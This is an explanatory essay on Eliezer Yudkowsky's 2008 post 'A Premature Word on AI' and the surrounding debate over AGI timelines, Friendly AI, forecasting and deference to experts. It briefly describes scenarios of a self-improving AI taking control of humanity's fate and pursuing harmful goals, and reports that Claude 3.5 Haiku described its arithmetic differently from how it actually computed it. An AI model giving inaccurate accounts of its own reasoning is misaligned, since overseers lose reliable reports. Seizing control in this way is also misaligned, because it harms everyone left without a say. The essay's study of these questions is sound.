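# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "A Premature Word on AI" (2008) and its answer to AI sceptics

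## The sceptics the post answered

"A Premature Word on AI" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 31 May 2008. It answers Roger Schank, a pioneer of AI research, and Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog, who both thought that human-level artificial intelligence was a very long way off. Nobody in 2008 knew how to build it. Yudkowsky disagreed with them about what kind of progress it needed, and about what people could reasonably say about how long it would take when they didn't know how to do it.

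Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, but he had first worked in AI for nine years, from 1984 to 1993 according to the American magazine Reason. Overcoming bias, which gave the blog its title, was his personal cause. In a talk summarised by the economics website Econlib, he urged his listeners to work on their own biases before taking up any other cause, because people who disagree with you "are usually more right than you think they are". That belief probably made him take notice when several veterans of a field told him the same thing, and it helps explain the weight he gave to Schank.

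Yudkowsky worked outside the universities. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, introduces him as a cofounder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose chief aim was to ensure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. In these circles "the singularity" meant, roughly, the time when machines overtake human intelligence and events become hard to foresee. Yudkowsky favoured a version that he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. If the technology that intelligence produces can in turn improve intelligence, each gain helps to find the next. Through this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, a machine might climb quickly from modest ability to far beyond the human level.

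Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Its opposite is "narrow" AI, which is built for one task. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, classes the robots of the day as narrow because they could not learn new skills. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose designers have given it goals that are good for people and will stay that way. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he treats building one as an architectural problem of finding the design features that would produce a benevolent mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson contrasts Friendly AI with an AI that pursues an arbitrary objective, such as making as many paperclips as possible, even when this harms people. Building a Friendly AI is harder than building an AGI because it includes that task.

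### Schank changes his mind

In 2008, the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about and why. In his reply, *AI?*, Schank (2008) recalled telling reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. It had seemed "a safe answer since no one could ever tell me I was wrong". He no longer believed it, partly because he had grown a lot older while the field had come "barely closer" to the goal.

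The other reasons concern what the early researchers had tried to copy. They chose behaviour that looked intelligent, above all chess, and built machines to match it. Schank came to think this was a mistake, because chess players plan methodically and most human thinking is nothing like that. People learn all the time. Each new experience reminds them of earlier ones, and they find the right memory using an indexing method they learned without noticing. They spend twenty years or more learning to speak properly, make good decisions and get on with others, and still cannot explain how they do any of it.

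That leaves a programmer with nothing to write down. Schank's example is the expert system, a program that worked from a long list of rules meant to capture what a specialist knows. Human experts get faster as they learn more, but each added rule made the program slower. He took this as a sign that expertise did not consist of consciously stated rules, and that researchers should have asked what people meant when they said they had a gut feeling or just knew a thing when they saw it. He added that the reasons people give for their actions are mostly ones they work out afterwards. He went further and said that a machine intelligent in the human way would have to dream because it needed to, have intuitions that turned out well, have driving goals that affected how it saw the world, and have a personality that nobody had installed.

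Schank argued that AI could and should build "specialized intelligences" instead. One would know every shipping accident that had ever happened, and why. Another would know every sales story and its lesson, and could brief a salesman on his way to a customer. A third would index past government decisions so that a president could apply them to a current crisis. All of them would make "lousy companions". He said AI in the traditional sense would not come in his lifetime or his grandson's, though he allowed that a new kind of machine intelligence might one day evolve and surpass us.

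Schank's own work had gone this way long before. He reported in *Where's the AI?* (1991) that his Institute for the Learning Sciences at Northwestern University had spent its first two years on educational software for schools and businesses. So the essay describes a settled conviction, and he had tested the older approach at first hand. But it supports his forecast less well than it appears to. His point about unspoken knowledge counts against writing out rules, but not against a machine that learns such knowledge from examples, as children do. His test for "AI in the traditional sense" is also odd, because a system could do the full range of human intellectual work, and so count as AGI, yet fail the test for lacking dreams or a personality. He also did not estimate how much remained to be discovered or how fast the field was discovering it, which a forecast two generations long would seem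 to need.

### Hanson and the old-timer view

Hanson quoted Schank's essay at length in "A.I. Old-Timers", the post Yudkowsky was answering. His excerpt kept the two forecasts and the passage on specialized intelligences, but cut the whole middle, where Schank made his argument about learning, rules and intuition. Readers who knew the essay only from this excerpt would have seen Schank replace one prediction with another because he had grown older and machines had hardly improved. Yudkowsky responded to the predictions and did not discuss the failure of expert systems.

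Hanson commented that Schank's opinion was close to the one he himself had held after nine years of research, with one exception. Schank had in mind machines that programmers design, but Hanson thought whole brain emulation might be another route. Engineers would scan a human brain and run the copy in software, which would require good enough scanners, computers and models of brain cells, but no theory of intelligence. Hanson guessed that if emulation proved feasible within the next century, it would succeed before machines designed by programmers did. While preparing a magazine article on the subject, he had also asked AGI enthusiasts for the best analyses arguing that progress by other routes would be rapid.

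He then called the veterans' opinion the old-timer view and defined it in a clarification appended to the post. According to this view, AI mostly requires "lots and lots of little innovations", and researchers have a rough sense of how many more they need to get near human-level general performance and how fast they can collect them. People who look for big innovations mostly rediscover the same old ideas, which add little by comparison.

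Put that way, the forecast is the number of small innovations still needed for human-level AI divided by the number the field produces each year. If five thousand remained and fifty arrived each year, the wait would be a century. Hanson supplied no figure for either quantity, and his wording ("a rough sense") suggests that the veterans had none. The calculation also assumes that the innovations are about equally valuable and that the rate stays constant. One idea that made a thousand of them unnecessary would shorten the wait, and so would a tool that helped researchers find them faster. Yudkowsky believed both were possible, so on this definition he and Hanson disagreed from the first step.

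Besides Schank and himself, Hanson cited Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, and Peter Norvig, director of research at Google. He had met both at a recent gathering at Google, where Brooks told him that he and Norvig had tried, politely and without much success, to explain the standard view at a Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky's institute held that conference in San Francisco in September 2007 for about 600 people. Attendees' accounts give some idea of what Brooks and Norvig said there, which only partly matches Hanson's definition.

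Norvig's talk comes closer to it. According to one attendee's account, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), he told the audience that he was used to predicting gains of one or two per cent at a time, and that the singularity was "a period, not a point". He had also searched the scholarly literature since 1968 for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous", and found that the claims of novelty sounded alike from one decade to the next. He concluded that the field was not on the verge of a major discovery. The test is entertaining but weak, because the author of a true breakthrough would probably have used the same phrase. Norvig went on to list what an AGI would require: a logic that handles both probabilities and statements about objects and their relations, layered representations and problem solving, and learning over all this from a great deal of data, continuously and efficiently.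 Each of these half a dozen items may require hundreds of small inventions, but the list reads more like a plan with a few large gaps. Bailey reports that Norvig also doubted whether progress was accelerating at all, given that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century.

Brooks emphasised different points. In Corwin's account, he described a gradual spread of smart machines through society and said that AI emerging by accident was about as plausible as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. He also suggested that people may not be clever enough to build an AGI. Brooks has since repeated this point in an essay, where he calls AGI possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many pundits say. His argument is about human ability, and he gives no count of innovations to support it. Brooks may well have said more to Hanson in private than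 he said on stage. Still, the veterans clearly shared the conclusion that AGI was distant and would not arrive in a burst. The reasoning about many small steps is Hanson's summary of their views, and it fits his own experience best.

Hanson brought in two further signs of doubt. One was a remark by the novelist Greg Egan, who had written that most transhumanists (people who hope to transcend human limits through technology) might as well belong to a "religious cargo cult" based on the belief that "self-modifying AI will have magical powers". The remark was harsh, and awkward for Yudkowsky because he thought Egan's *Permutation City* was the best science-fiction book ever written, according to *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*. It is weak evidence about AI, since it is a judgement on the believers.

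The other was the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, the engineers' magazine, which was devoted to the singularity and which Hanson called largely sceptical. The editor's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, is sceptical in tone: "The emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake." But the editor was mainly criticising people who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds to computers in the next few decades. He was much milder about machine intelligence, calling the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and saying he thought it a matter of time before someone re-created its functions, including consciousness. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the story of the singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. The contents list in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) shows a range of opinion, with a closing article by Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction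 writer who had launched the modern idea, and one by Hanson himself on how cheap machines of merely human intellect would affect employment. A blog post on the issue, *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*, also finds both enthusiasm and scepticism, sometimes within a single article, so the issue supports Hanson's case less than his description implies.

Hanson's sharpest disagreement was with Yudkowsky's scenario, and it does not depend on any of these authorities. Yudkowsky strongly emphasised how easily an AI could alter its own architecture. Hanson replied that people can change themselves too: they reorganise their groups, train themselves in new habits of thought, and could in principle take a knife to their own brain cells. He granted that an AI with a well-chosen modular structure might do better. But he thought it "on its face rather unlikely" that someone would soon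 write software that let a single computer use this advantage to improve itself so fast that, within a few months, humanity's fate would depend on how friendly it felt. He saw too many other huge barriers in the way.

Hanson's complaint was only that too many people took the scenario for the default future. He said that it was possible and that someone should think about it, and he was content for Yudkowsky to do so. One could accept all of this and still hold that AGI might come early, followed by a more gradual rise.

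### A reply ahead of schedule

The reply went up on the same day as another of Yudkowsky's posts, "Class Project", and a day before "The Rhythm of Disagreement", in which he went through cases of his own to show when he defers to experts. He was partway through a long run of daily essays on reasoning and had just finished a stretch on quantum physics. He called the new piece premature because, as he admitted at the start, he was not really ready to write about AI. He thought readers would find it odd without the groundwork, and he told them to imagine how much odder it would have seemed before his recent essays on Einstein and on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He wanted to lay more groundwork before debating the matter with Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their fuller debate, which came late that year.

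Yudkowsky names Schank and Hanson as his targets. A later notice inviting readers to discuss the essay again, *[SEQ RERUN] A Premature Word on AI*, adds "and others" and describes the essay as an argument against the idea that friendly general AI is "an insurmountable problem". Neither man had said that; Schank had said AI would take two generations or more, and Hanson had said that a sudden takeoff was unlikely. Scott Aaronson's best-known sceptical essay on the subject, *The Singularity Is Far*, was posted on 7 September, more than three months after Yudkowsky's, so Yudkowsky was not answering him. In that essay, Aaronson (2008) guessed at a slog of centuries or millennia.

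Yudkowsky argues that general AI is extremely hard, and that most people in the field avoid the hard part, either by turning to smaller problems such as chess or by blaming past failures on a lack of computing power. Real progress, he says, means coming to understand something that used to be mysterious, as researchers have done by using probability theory and the mathematics of cause and effect. Schank cannot know how long the remaining discoveries will take, because he does not know what they are, and such ignorance should widen a forecast in both directions instead of pushing it far into the future. Theoretical breakthroughs can be any size and come without warning. Blind evolution also got from earlier hominids to human beings, which he thinks strongly contradicts the idea that each step towards human intelligence takes exponentially more effort than the last.

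## Why general AI is hard, and what would count as progress

Yudkowsky begins the post by saying that he never expected AI to be easy. He took it on because he thought it was worth 150,000 human lives a day, roughly the number of people who die each day worldwide, and says he would otherwise have run away and hidden. Most of the people he knew who were trying to build AGI had started out thinking it was much easier than it looked to him, and he suspected that this was why they were still trying.

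### Ways of running away

Yudkowsky argues that a problem seems impossible when you can't think of a way to solve it, and frightening when you don't know what to do next. AGI seems both. A researcher who works on it directly may spend years in front of a blank sheet of paper with nothing to show an employer. Working on chess programs is more comfortable, because there is always another improvement to make. It is also comfortable to blame the failure of past AI projects on slow computers, because then researchers only have to wait for better machines, not find a missing idea.

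Yudkowsky calls "computing power" a mysterious answer to a mysterious question, because believing it doesn't help you predict anything. Even if you believe that intelligence emerges from enough computing power, you still can't say which abilities a bigger machine will gain first, or why a child learns to talk while a supercomputer that forecasts the weather does not. You can explain any outcome by saying that there was enough computing power or too little. "Complexity" and "knowledge" have the same defects when people offer them as the whole explanation.

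This only partly answers the sceptics. Hanson replied in the comments that, as far as he could tell, veteran researchers gave only moderate weight to slow computers and complained mainly about how slowly useful ideas arrived. Schank himself had called the field's devotion to chess a mistake. Retreating to a smaller problem also sometimes helps. In 2017 the company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and its designers drew on decades of work on game-playing machines.

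Yudkowsky is more persuasive about incentives. Universities reward work that reliably leads to a publication, and searching for an insight nobody has had yet is too uncertain to do that. He says such a search means trying to be Judea Pearl or Laplace, which professors don't know how to teach. These obstacles would keep people away from the central problem even if none of them were afraid of it.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the fear comes from Friendly AI. When he described that problem to people working on AGI, they reeled back and told him it would be too difficult. He concluded that they had the same reflex as everyone else, and that AGI had not triggered it only because they underestimated how hard it was. But they may have judged Friendly AI too difficult after thinking about it. Yudkowsky also offered other explanations around the same time. In a paper he links to at the end of the post,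 he points to the field's past embarrassments, which meant that even discussing human-level AI took some daring, and researchers were tempted to congratulate themselves and stop there. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay of September 2008, he suggests that researchers can easily imagine a rival beating them or their company running out of money, but that killing billions of people by mistake feels less real to them. Each explanation may fit some researchers, but all of them rest on his impressions from conversation.

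### What understanding looks like

Yudkowsky gives two examples of the kind of understanding he counts as progress. In each, a piece of mathematics showed why a series of improvised methods had never quite worked.

Expert systems in the 1970s used rules that were only probably true, so some programmers gave each rule a "certainty factor" and combined the factors by formula. If two rules each supported a conclusion with a factor of 0.6, the program computed 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84. This is reasonable if the rules draw on separate evidence. But if both rely on the same newspaper report, the program counts the report twice, and the programmer has to add another rule to correct the error.

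The Dutch book argument shows that someone whose degrees of belief don't follow the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone might give a 60 per cent chance to rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance to no rain. She would then value a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at 60 cents too. A bookmaker could sell her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she would lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she had given each outcome a 40 per cent chance, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two figures add up to 100 per cent, and similar bets can be used to argue for the other rules of probability.

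The physicist Richard Cox reached the same rules without betting. He asked for a measure of plausibility that used ordinary numbers, agreed with logic, and made the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once A is known. He showed that any such measure is ordinary probability on a different scale, though later mathematicians found that the proof needs further technical assumptions. Yudkowsky means this when he says that someone who has seen the structure can represent probability with log odds or smoke signals. A programmer can write 60 per cent as odds of 3 to 2, or take the logarithm of those odds, and the reasoning stays the same.

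Neither result determines what a machine should believe. A man in the Sahara can give 99 per cent to rain tomorrow and 1 per cent to no rain, and no bookmaker could use those probabilities to sell him a set of bets that loses money whatever the weather. The calculations also quickly become unmanageable, since a full table of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion entries.

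Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, dealt with much of that second difficulty by drawing facts as points in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. If each of the thirty facts depends directly on at most three others, the graph needs no more than 240 numbers. The graph also distinguishes causes from evidence. A program given the rules "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, it probably rained" may conclude from the sprinkler that it rained. Researchers invented ever more elaborate "default logics" to block such inferences. A causal graph avoids this problem because the sprinkler accounts for the wet grass and so makes rain less likely.

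Yudkowsky complains that most people who say they intend to build AGI understand neither of these two insights. He adds that the insights are far from sufficient, and that anyone who tries to go further while still missing a key idea "will fail just like any other AGI project" and end up with a growing patchwork that never works as hoped.

In the comments he said the problem he had chosen for himself was reflectivity, or how a system can reason about its own reasoning and change it soundly. He said he didn't understand some basic things about it and knew of nobody who did. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. A program that rewrites itself needs grounds for trusting the new version, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So the program has no simple way to prove that a successor using the same rules will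 reason soundly. This matters for Friendly AI because a machine that improves itself has to keep its goals through every revision.

### The case for Friendly AI

In the post, Yudkowsky assumes that Friendly AI matters and links to a paper that argues for it. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributes the danger to people overestimating how well they understand AI. Yudkowsky (2006) notes in a draft of the paper that building a star from hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers have no reputation for promising to build stars and then failing.

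People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains are so alike, but people also do it where it doesn't work. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. Their subjects still pictured it in strongly human terms. Yet possible minds vary enormously, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. So nobody can assume that a machine will share human goals just because it is intelligent. He also thinks people underrate what such a machine could do, because when they hear the word "intelligence" they compare Einstein with other people when they should be comparing people with mice.

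Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry thirty tons because they choose a design they understand. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead pile up working algorithms until the whole became intelligent, without deeply understanding how it worked. He feared they would then trust it to be friendly on grounds no better than an alchemist's. He thought ignorance alone would not be deadly if the researchers recognized it.

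The argument is a good reason not to assume that an AI will be safe, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. It also has a gap, because engineers don't pick a mind at random from all the possible ones, and their methods might tend to produce minds that resemble ours.

### Copying the brain

One commenter asked what the veterans thought of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain by mid-century. Yudkowsky dismissed the question and suggested that he and Hanson discuss only ideas that at least one of them found plausible. The answer was odd because Hanson took whole brain emulation seriously.

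Asked for a reference, Yudkowsky pointed to the eleventh section of his paper. The commenter replied that it did not rule the route out and seemed to give it a reasonable chance. Yudkowsky conceded that the section's argument was not conclusive. He then recalled asking Kurzweil why he kept talking about modelling the brain. Kurzweil had answered, in effect, that this way nobody needed to understand intelligence, and Yudkowsky had told him that doing it without understanding would always be the most difficult way. He compared this to the many early flying machines that had feathers and a beak but didn't fly. He argued that by the time engineers have made any headway in copying a natural system, they understand it well enough to build something different, as they do with walking robots. He challenged readers to name one case where someone had reproduced a system by duplicating its smallest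 parts without understanding how the higher levels worked.

The commenter thought this was usually true but asked whether the veterans had considered brain modelling before forecasting a delay of generations. He proposed a prediction market question on which would come first, a complete working model of a mouse brain or a chatbot that could regularly pass for human in an hour's conversation with an ordinary eight-year-old. The chatbots came first. Yudkowsky was right that engineers would not build AI by copying the brain, but the people who built the chatbots also built them without understanding intelligence, which he had told Kurzweil was the hardest route.

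### The test of deep learning

Modern chatbots run on neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. During training, a program works out how a small change in each number would affect the error in the output, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. Yudkowsky explained the training method clearly in another 2008 post, and was astonished that researchers took seventeen years to get from the first simple network, in 1957, to a way of training layered ones.

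Since about 2012, researchers have used the same basic method, with far more data and computing power, to build systems that recognise images, converse, write software and prove theorems. They found reliable rules of thumb for how far the average error would fall as they scaled up, but had no theory from which to derive the abilities that appeared.

Computing power still doesn't explain intelligence. If all you know about a model is how much computation went into training it, you can't say how it adds two numbers, or why it fails at one task and manages a similar one. The appeal to hardware is a little more informative than it was in 2008, because scaling rules now predict a model's average error, but they don't explain how the model thinks.

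Yudkowsky never quite makes the separate claim that computing power will not *produce* intelligence, but he does treat the appeal to hardware as an evasion, and he contrasts real progress with bigger and faster computers. This part of the post has aged badly, because slow hardware turned out to be a large part of why earlier neural networks had disappointed. His warning that projects without the missing insight would fail can be right only if better training methods and network designs count as the insight. They are clever inventions, but their inventors could not use them to explain intelligence in the way that Pearl could explain the wet grass.

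Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, went further in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other clever people who have thought about the subject for a long time. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed human beings, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute announced a new programming language, Flare, in extravagant terms. He also wrote papers on how to design a mind, but as far as Garfinkel knew, nobody had built anything significant on them. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had badly underrated the importance of computing power and data. The 2001 forecast is hard to reconcile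 with the opening of the 2008 post, where Yudkowsky recalls that he had been ready to work on AI for the rest of his life.

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and admitted he had not properly read some of the technical papers. He later conceded he had not adequately supported his main claim about deference. Yudkowsky had also publicly disowned his work from before 2003, which includes several of the worst misses. Garfinkel replied that this disavowal was mainly about Yudkowsky's failure to take the danger of AI seriously, not his habit of overconfident prediction.

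The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, answered that the critics had misread Yudkowsky. Gwern agreed that Flare had been ludicrous. But he said Yudkowsky had never claimed that deep learning or simulated evolution couldn't work, only that they would be extremely dangerous when they did, and that safety required methods with formal guarantees. Elsewhere Gwern conceded that Yudkowsky had been wrong about the timing, as had Gwern himself and nearly everyone else who looked at neural networks in those years, when the best that enthusiasts could show was a program that read handwritten digits.

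Yudkowsky's writing from the time supports much of this. In the 2006 draft, he likens early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, but in the next paragraph he describes researchers stumbling into a working AI that they do not understand. He did not bet on older, logic-based AI either, and wrote in 2008 that it would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. One critic, who had accused him of still favouring symbolic AI in 2015 or 2016, found the old Facebook exchanges in January 2026 and saw that important details of the accusation were misremembered. Still, although Yudkowsky allowed that neural networks might work, in 2008 he gave readers no reason to think they were the likely route and told them to look for progress elsewhere.

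Yudkowsky was more accurate about how little anyone would understand the result. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked it how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Their tracing provides the kind of understanding Yudkowsky wanted, but only of a very small part of the model. The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took them hours.

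People disagree about how dangerous this ignorance is. Clara Collier, reviewing a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, pointed out that the leading models learn from human writing, and so take in human values and ways of thinking. An employee of Yudkowsky's institute replied that engineers who grow a system have even less reason for confidence than engineers who build one from parts they understand. Collier's point weakens the comparison with the petunia, since training on human text is nothing like picking at random from all possible minds. But a model can learn a great deal about what people value without ending up with the same goals, and the methods Anthropic's researchers used in 2025 were far from able to check whether it had.

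## Predicting AI without knowing how to build it

If nobody understands how to make a general intelligence, it is hard to see how anybody could know how long it will take. Yudkowsky asked Schank what he thought he knew about research that had not happened yet, and how he thought he knew it. Schank would need to know what the best solution was to say how soon it could arrive.

Yudkowsky distinguishes careful futurism from sloppy futurism. A careful forecaster allows for the biases she knows about, breaks the question into logical parts and gives each estimate a confidence interval, a range she thinks has, say, an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. She makes the range wider where she knows less. A sloppy forecaster makes up something "that sounds neat". Yudkowsky thinks most futurism is sloppy, including both of Schank's predictions. As he tells it, the young Schank promised reporters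 something marvellous. When progress disappointed him, he made a new prediction that suited his sadder mood and still gave him something to tell reporters.

Yudkowsky also thought the new prediction didn't follow from anything. People can build a program that knows every shipping accident, but that doesn't mean they will build nothing else. Human brains can design guns, skyscrapers and DNA synthesizers without evolving new adaptations for each. If nothing in the brain is magic, someone can eventually recreate that ability. He argued that a machine of at least human power would dominate the course of history, even in a world that also had the shipping programs. This is a reason to expect AGI at some point, but not by any particular date.

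Some readers took Schank's remark that nobody could ever tell him he was wrong as a confession of deliberate carelessness. Hanson disagreed, saying that an older man may blame his younger self for carelessness that wasn't deliberate, since everyone is tempted to cut corners where nobody can check. Yudkowsky granted that both readings were possible, but said that most people who talk about AI fifty years ahead "are just making stuff up that fits their current mood", and that he would assume this of Schank until he saw evidence otherwise. Hanson answered that this presumption was so strong that nothing in the quoted text could change Yudkowsky's mind. Schank's full essay does give reasons, but none of them supports a specific number of years, so Yudkowsky's criticism of the forecasts holds up better than his guess about Schank's moods.

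### Ignorance in both directions

Yudkowsky advises anyone who knows little about a problem to "widen your confidence intervals in both directions". AI feels hard to people because they don't know how to do it. If they confidently forecast a very long wait because of that feeling, they treat their ignorance as knowledge. He contrasts AI with building a star out of hydrogen atoms. Physicists understand stars, so they know the job would take a huge amount of drudgery, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to say the same about AI.

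He gave no figures, but an invented illustration shows how much the width of a forecast matters. Each forecaster in the table is uncertain by a factor, not by a fixed number of years, so a wait of less than half her median is as likely as a wait of more than double it. (Statisticians call this a lognormal distribution.)

| Median wait | 80 per cent range | Chance of AGI within 20 years | Chance of a wait over 125 years |
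|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 years | 40 to 60 years | practically none | practically none |
| 50 years | 5 to 500 years | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 500 years | 50 to 5,000 years | 4 per cent | 78 per cent |

The forecaster with the narrow range can leave the dangers of AI to the next generation. Someone with the same median and a range of 5 to 500 years can't, because she sees a 30 per cent chance of facing them within 20 years. But the forecaster in the bottom row is just as uncertain, and she still thinks AI is very unlikely to arrive early. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't help us choose between medians of 50 and 500 years, and much of his disagreement with the sceptics was about that choice.

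Yudkowsky called AGI incredibly difficult, and a commenter asked him why that wasn't a reason to think it wouldn't happen soon. The difficulty should count for something, because problems that seem impossible to able people probably take longer, on average, than problems that don't.

The record of past failure is also evidence, though weaker than people often assume. The astrophysicist Richard Gott popularised a rough way to use it, which assumes that the present is a random moment in the whole time the problem stays unsolved. After 50 years of failure, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is then 50/(50 + *t*). This gives a median wait of another 50 years, a 29 per cent chance of success within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. The method is crude because it ignores everything except the time already spent, but its forecast is similar to the one in the middle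 row, and it does not support the argument that 50 years of failure rule out success in the next hundred.

Wide forecasts are also easy to misreport. In a chart of well-known people's views on the singularity, IEEE Spectrum labelled the philosopher Nick Bostrom a true believer who expected it within 30 years. Bostrom pointed out on Overcoming Bias that the magazine had also correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

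### Whose judgement to trust

Hanson was more interested in who should believe whom. Schank, Brooks and Norvig had far more experience of trying to build AI than Yudkowsky, as well as celebrated achievements. Hanson thought Schank was summing up what his career had taught him about the pace of progress, and naturally found it hard to explain his reasons.

This objection drew on a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Cowen and Hanson had discussed the theorem at length in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), where they thank Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they explain that two people cannot disagree if they reason by the laws of probability, would believe the same thing given the same information, and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows,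 and so on. Another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows.

For example, Ann and Bob both start with even odds on a claim, then see separate evidence. Ann's evidence makes the claim twice as likely to be true as false, so she says 67 per cent. Bob's makes it four times as likely, so he says 80 per cent. Each can work out from the other's figure how strong the other's evidence is. Together the evidence gives odds of 2 × 4, or 8 to 1, so both move to 89 per cent without describing what they saw.

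On this reasoning, Yudkowsky should have treated Schank's forecast as a summary of decades of experience and moved towards it. He replied by distinguishing Schank's knowledge of the human mind from his use of it to predict events six decades away, just as he distinguished Einstein's knowledge of physics from his use of it to talk about an impersonal deity. Yudkowsky didn't give much weight to the cognitive science either. He called most of the veterans "formidable old warriors with hopelessly obsolete arms and armor", and he was wary of applying Aumann's theorem to anyone born more than fifty years before him, or in some cases more than twenty.

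Hanson pointed out that these men were writing in 2008, not fifty years earlier, and presumably thought they were being careful. He bet that Yudkowsky didn't apply his rule to people younger than himself and thought his own age was close to the best one. He added that by 2028, Yudkowsky's idea of the best age would be twenty years higher.

Yudkowsky conceded that Norvig, who wrote the standard modern AI textbook with Stuart Russell, was a harder case. He called Norvig a powerful mind with modern weapons and suggested discussing the disagreement with him instead. Norvig is more than twenty years older than Yudkowsky, so Schank's age can't have been the real objection to him.

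The next day, in *The Rhythm of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky explained his objection to Schank, who belonged to an old school of AI whose programs shuffled symbols with suggestive names. A programmer could call a symbol HAPPINESS, but nothing in the machine corresponded to happiness. Yudkowsky thought that if a famous researcher of that school disagreed about the future of AI with a 21-year-old who had taken one course from Norvig's textbook, both would probably be wrong, but he would bet on the student.

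He also described wrongly doubting an expert. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the winning team in a race for driverless cars, set him a puzzle about two envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other. You open one and may then swap. Is there a method that always gives you a better than even chance of ending up with the larger sum, whatever the amounts? Yudkowsky said no. Thrun's answer was to swap at random, with a probability that falls as the sum you see rises. If the envelopes hold $2 and $4, you might swap half the time on seeing $2 and a quarter of the time on seeing $4. You would then end up with the $4 five times out of eight. Yudkowsky was sure this broke the principle that randomness can't help, and he needed a night's thought to see that the principle still held. He resolved to give Thrun more credit next time.

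Hanson saw tribal loyalty in these stories, because people who shared Yudkowsky's main commitments could shake his opinions while others only lost his respect. Yudkowsky asked how he should choose whom to trust, if not by their competence on other questions. Another reader reviewed the cases and found that Yudkowsky had changed his mind only about mathematics he hadn't considered before. When Yudkowsky learned that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the singularity "vanishingly unlikely", he became curious about Dennett's reasons but reported no change in his own estimate.

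Aumann's theorem can't settle this, because it applies only to people who already have good grounds to trust each other's reasoning. A better test is whether building AI makes someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive. People learn to judge well when they find out quickly and often whether they were right. Yudkowsky could check Thrun's answer overnight, but Schank had no way to check a forecast for the next century. Hanson was therefore asking for more deference than the veterans' experience justified. But Yudkowsky had no better training in such forecasting, and his own early forecasts had been far too confident.

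### Aaronson's long wait

In September 2008 Scott Aaronson made a fuller case for patience in *The Singularity Is Far*, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil that put the singularity around 2045. His main reason came from theoretical computer science, where people can state a problem precisely and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to ask which easier question they would have to answer first. Because vastly easier questions were still open, Aaronson didn't spend his life on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and he felt the same about human-level AI.

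He also suspected that by the time anyone came close to this distant goal, they would have found some reason why it was the wrong one. His own work in AI, programming robots to play football at Cornell, had taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. His other reasons had less to do with timing. Clever people were already thinking about the singularity, so he didn't need to. The Doomsday Argument, which holds that people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first of a vast number of people who will ever live, also lowered his hopes for a long and glorious future. Still, he allowed for surprises in his guess of centuries or millennia.

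Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of the key to AI with knowledge of how far away it was. He said powered flight had looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

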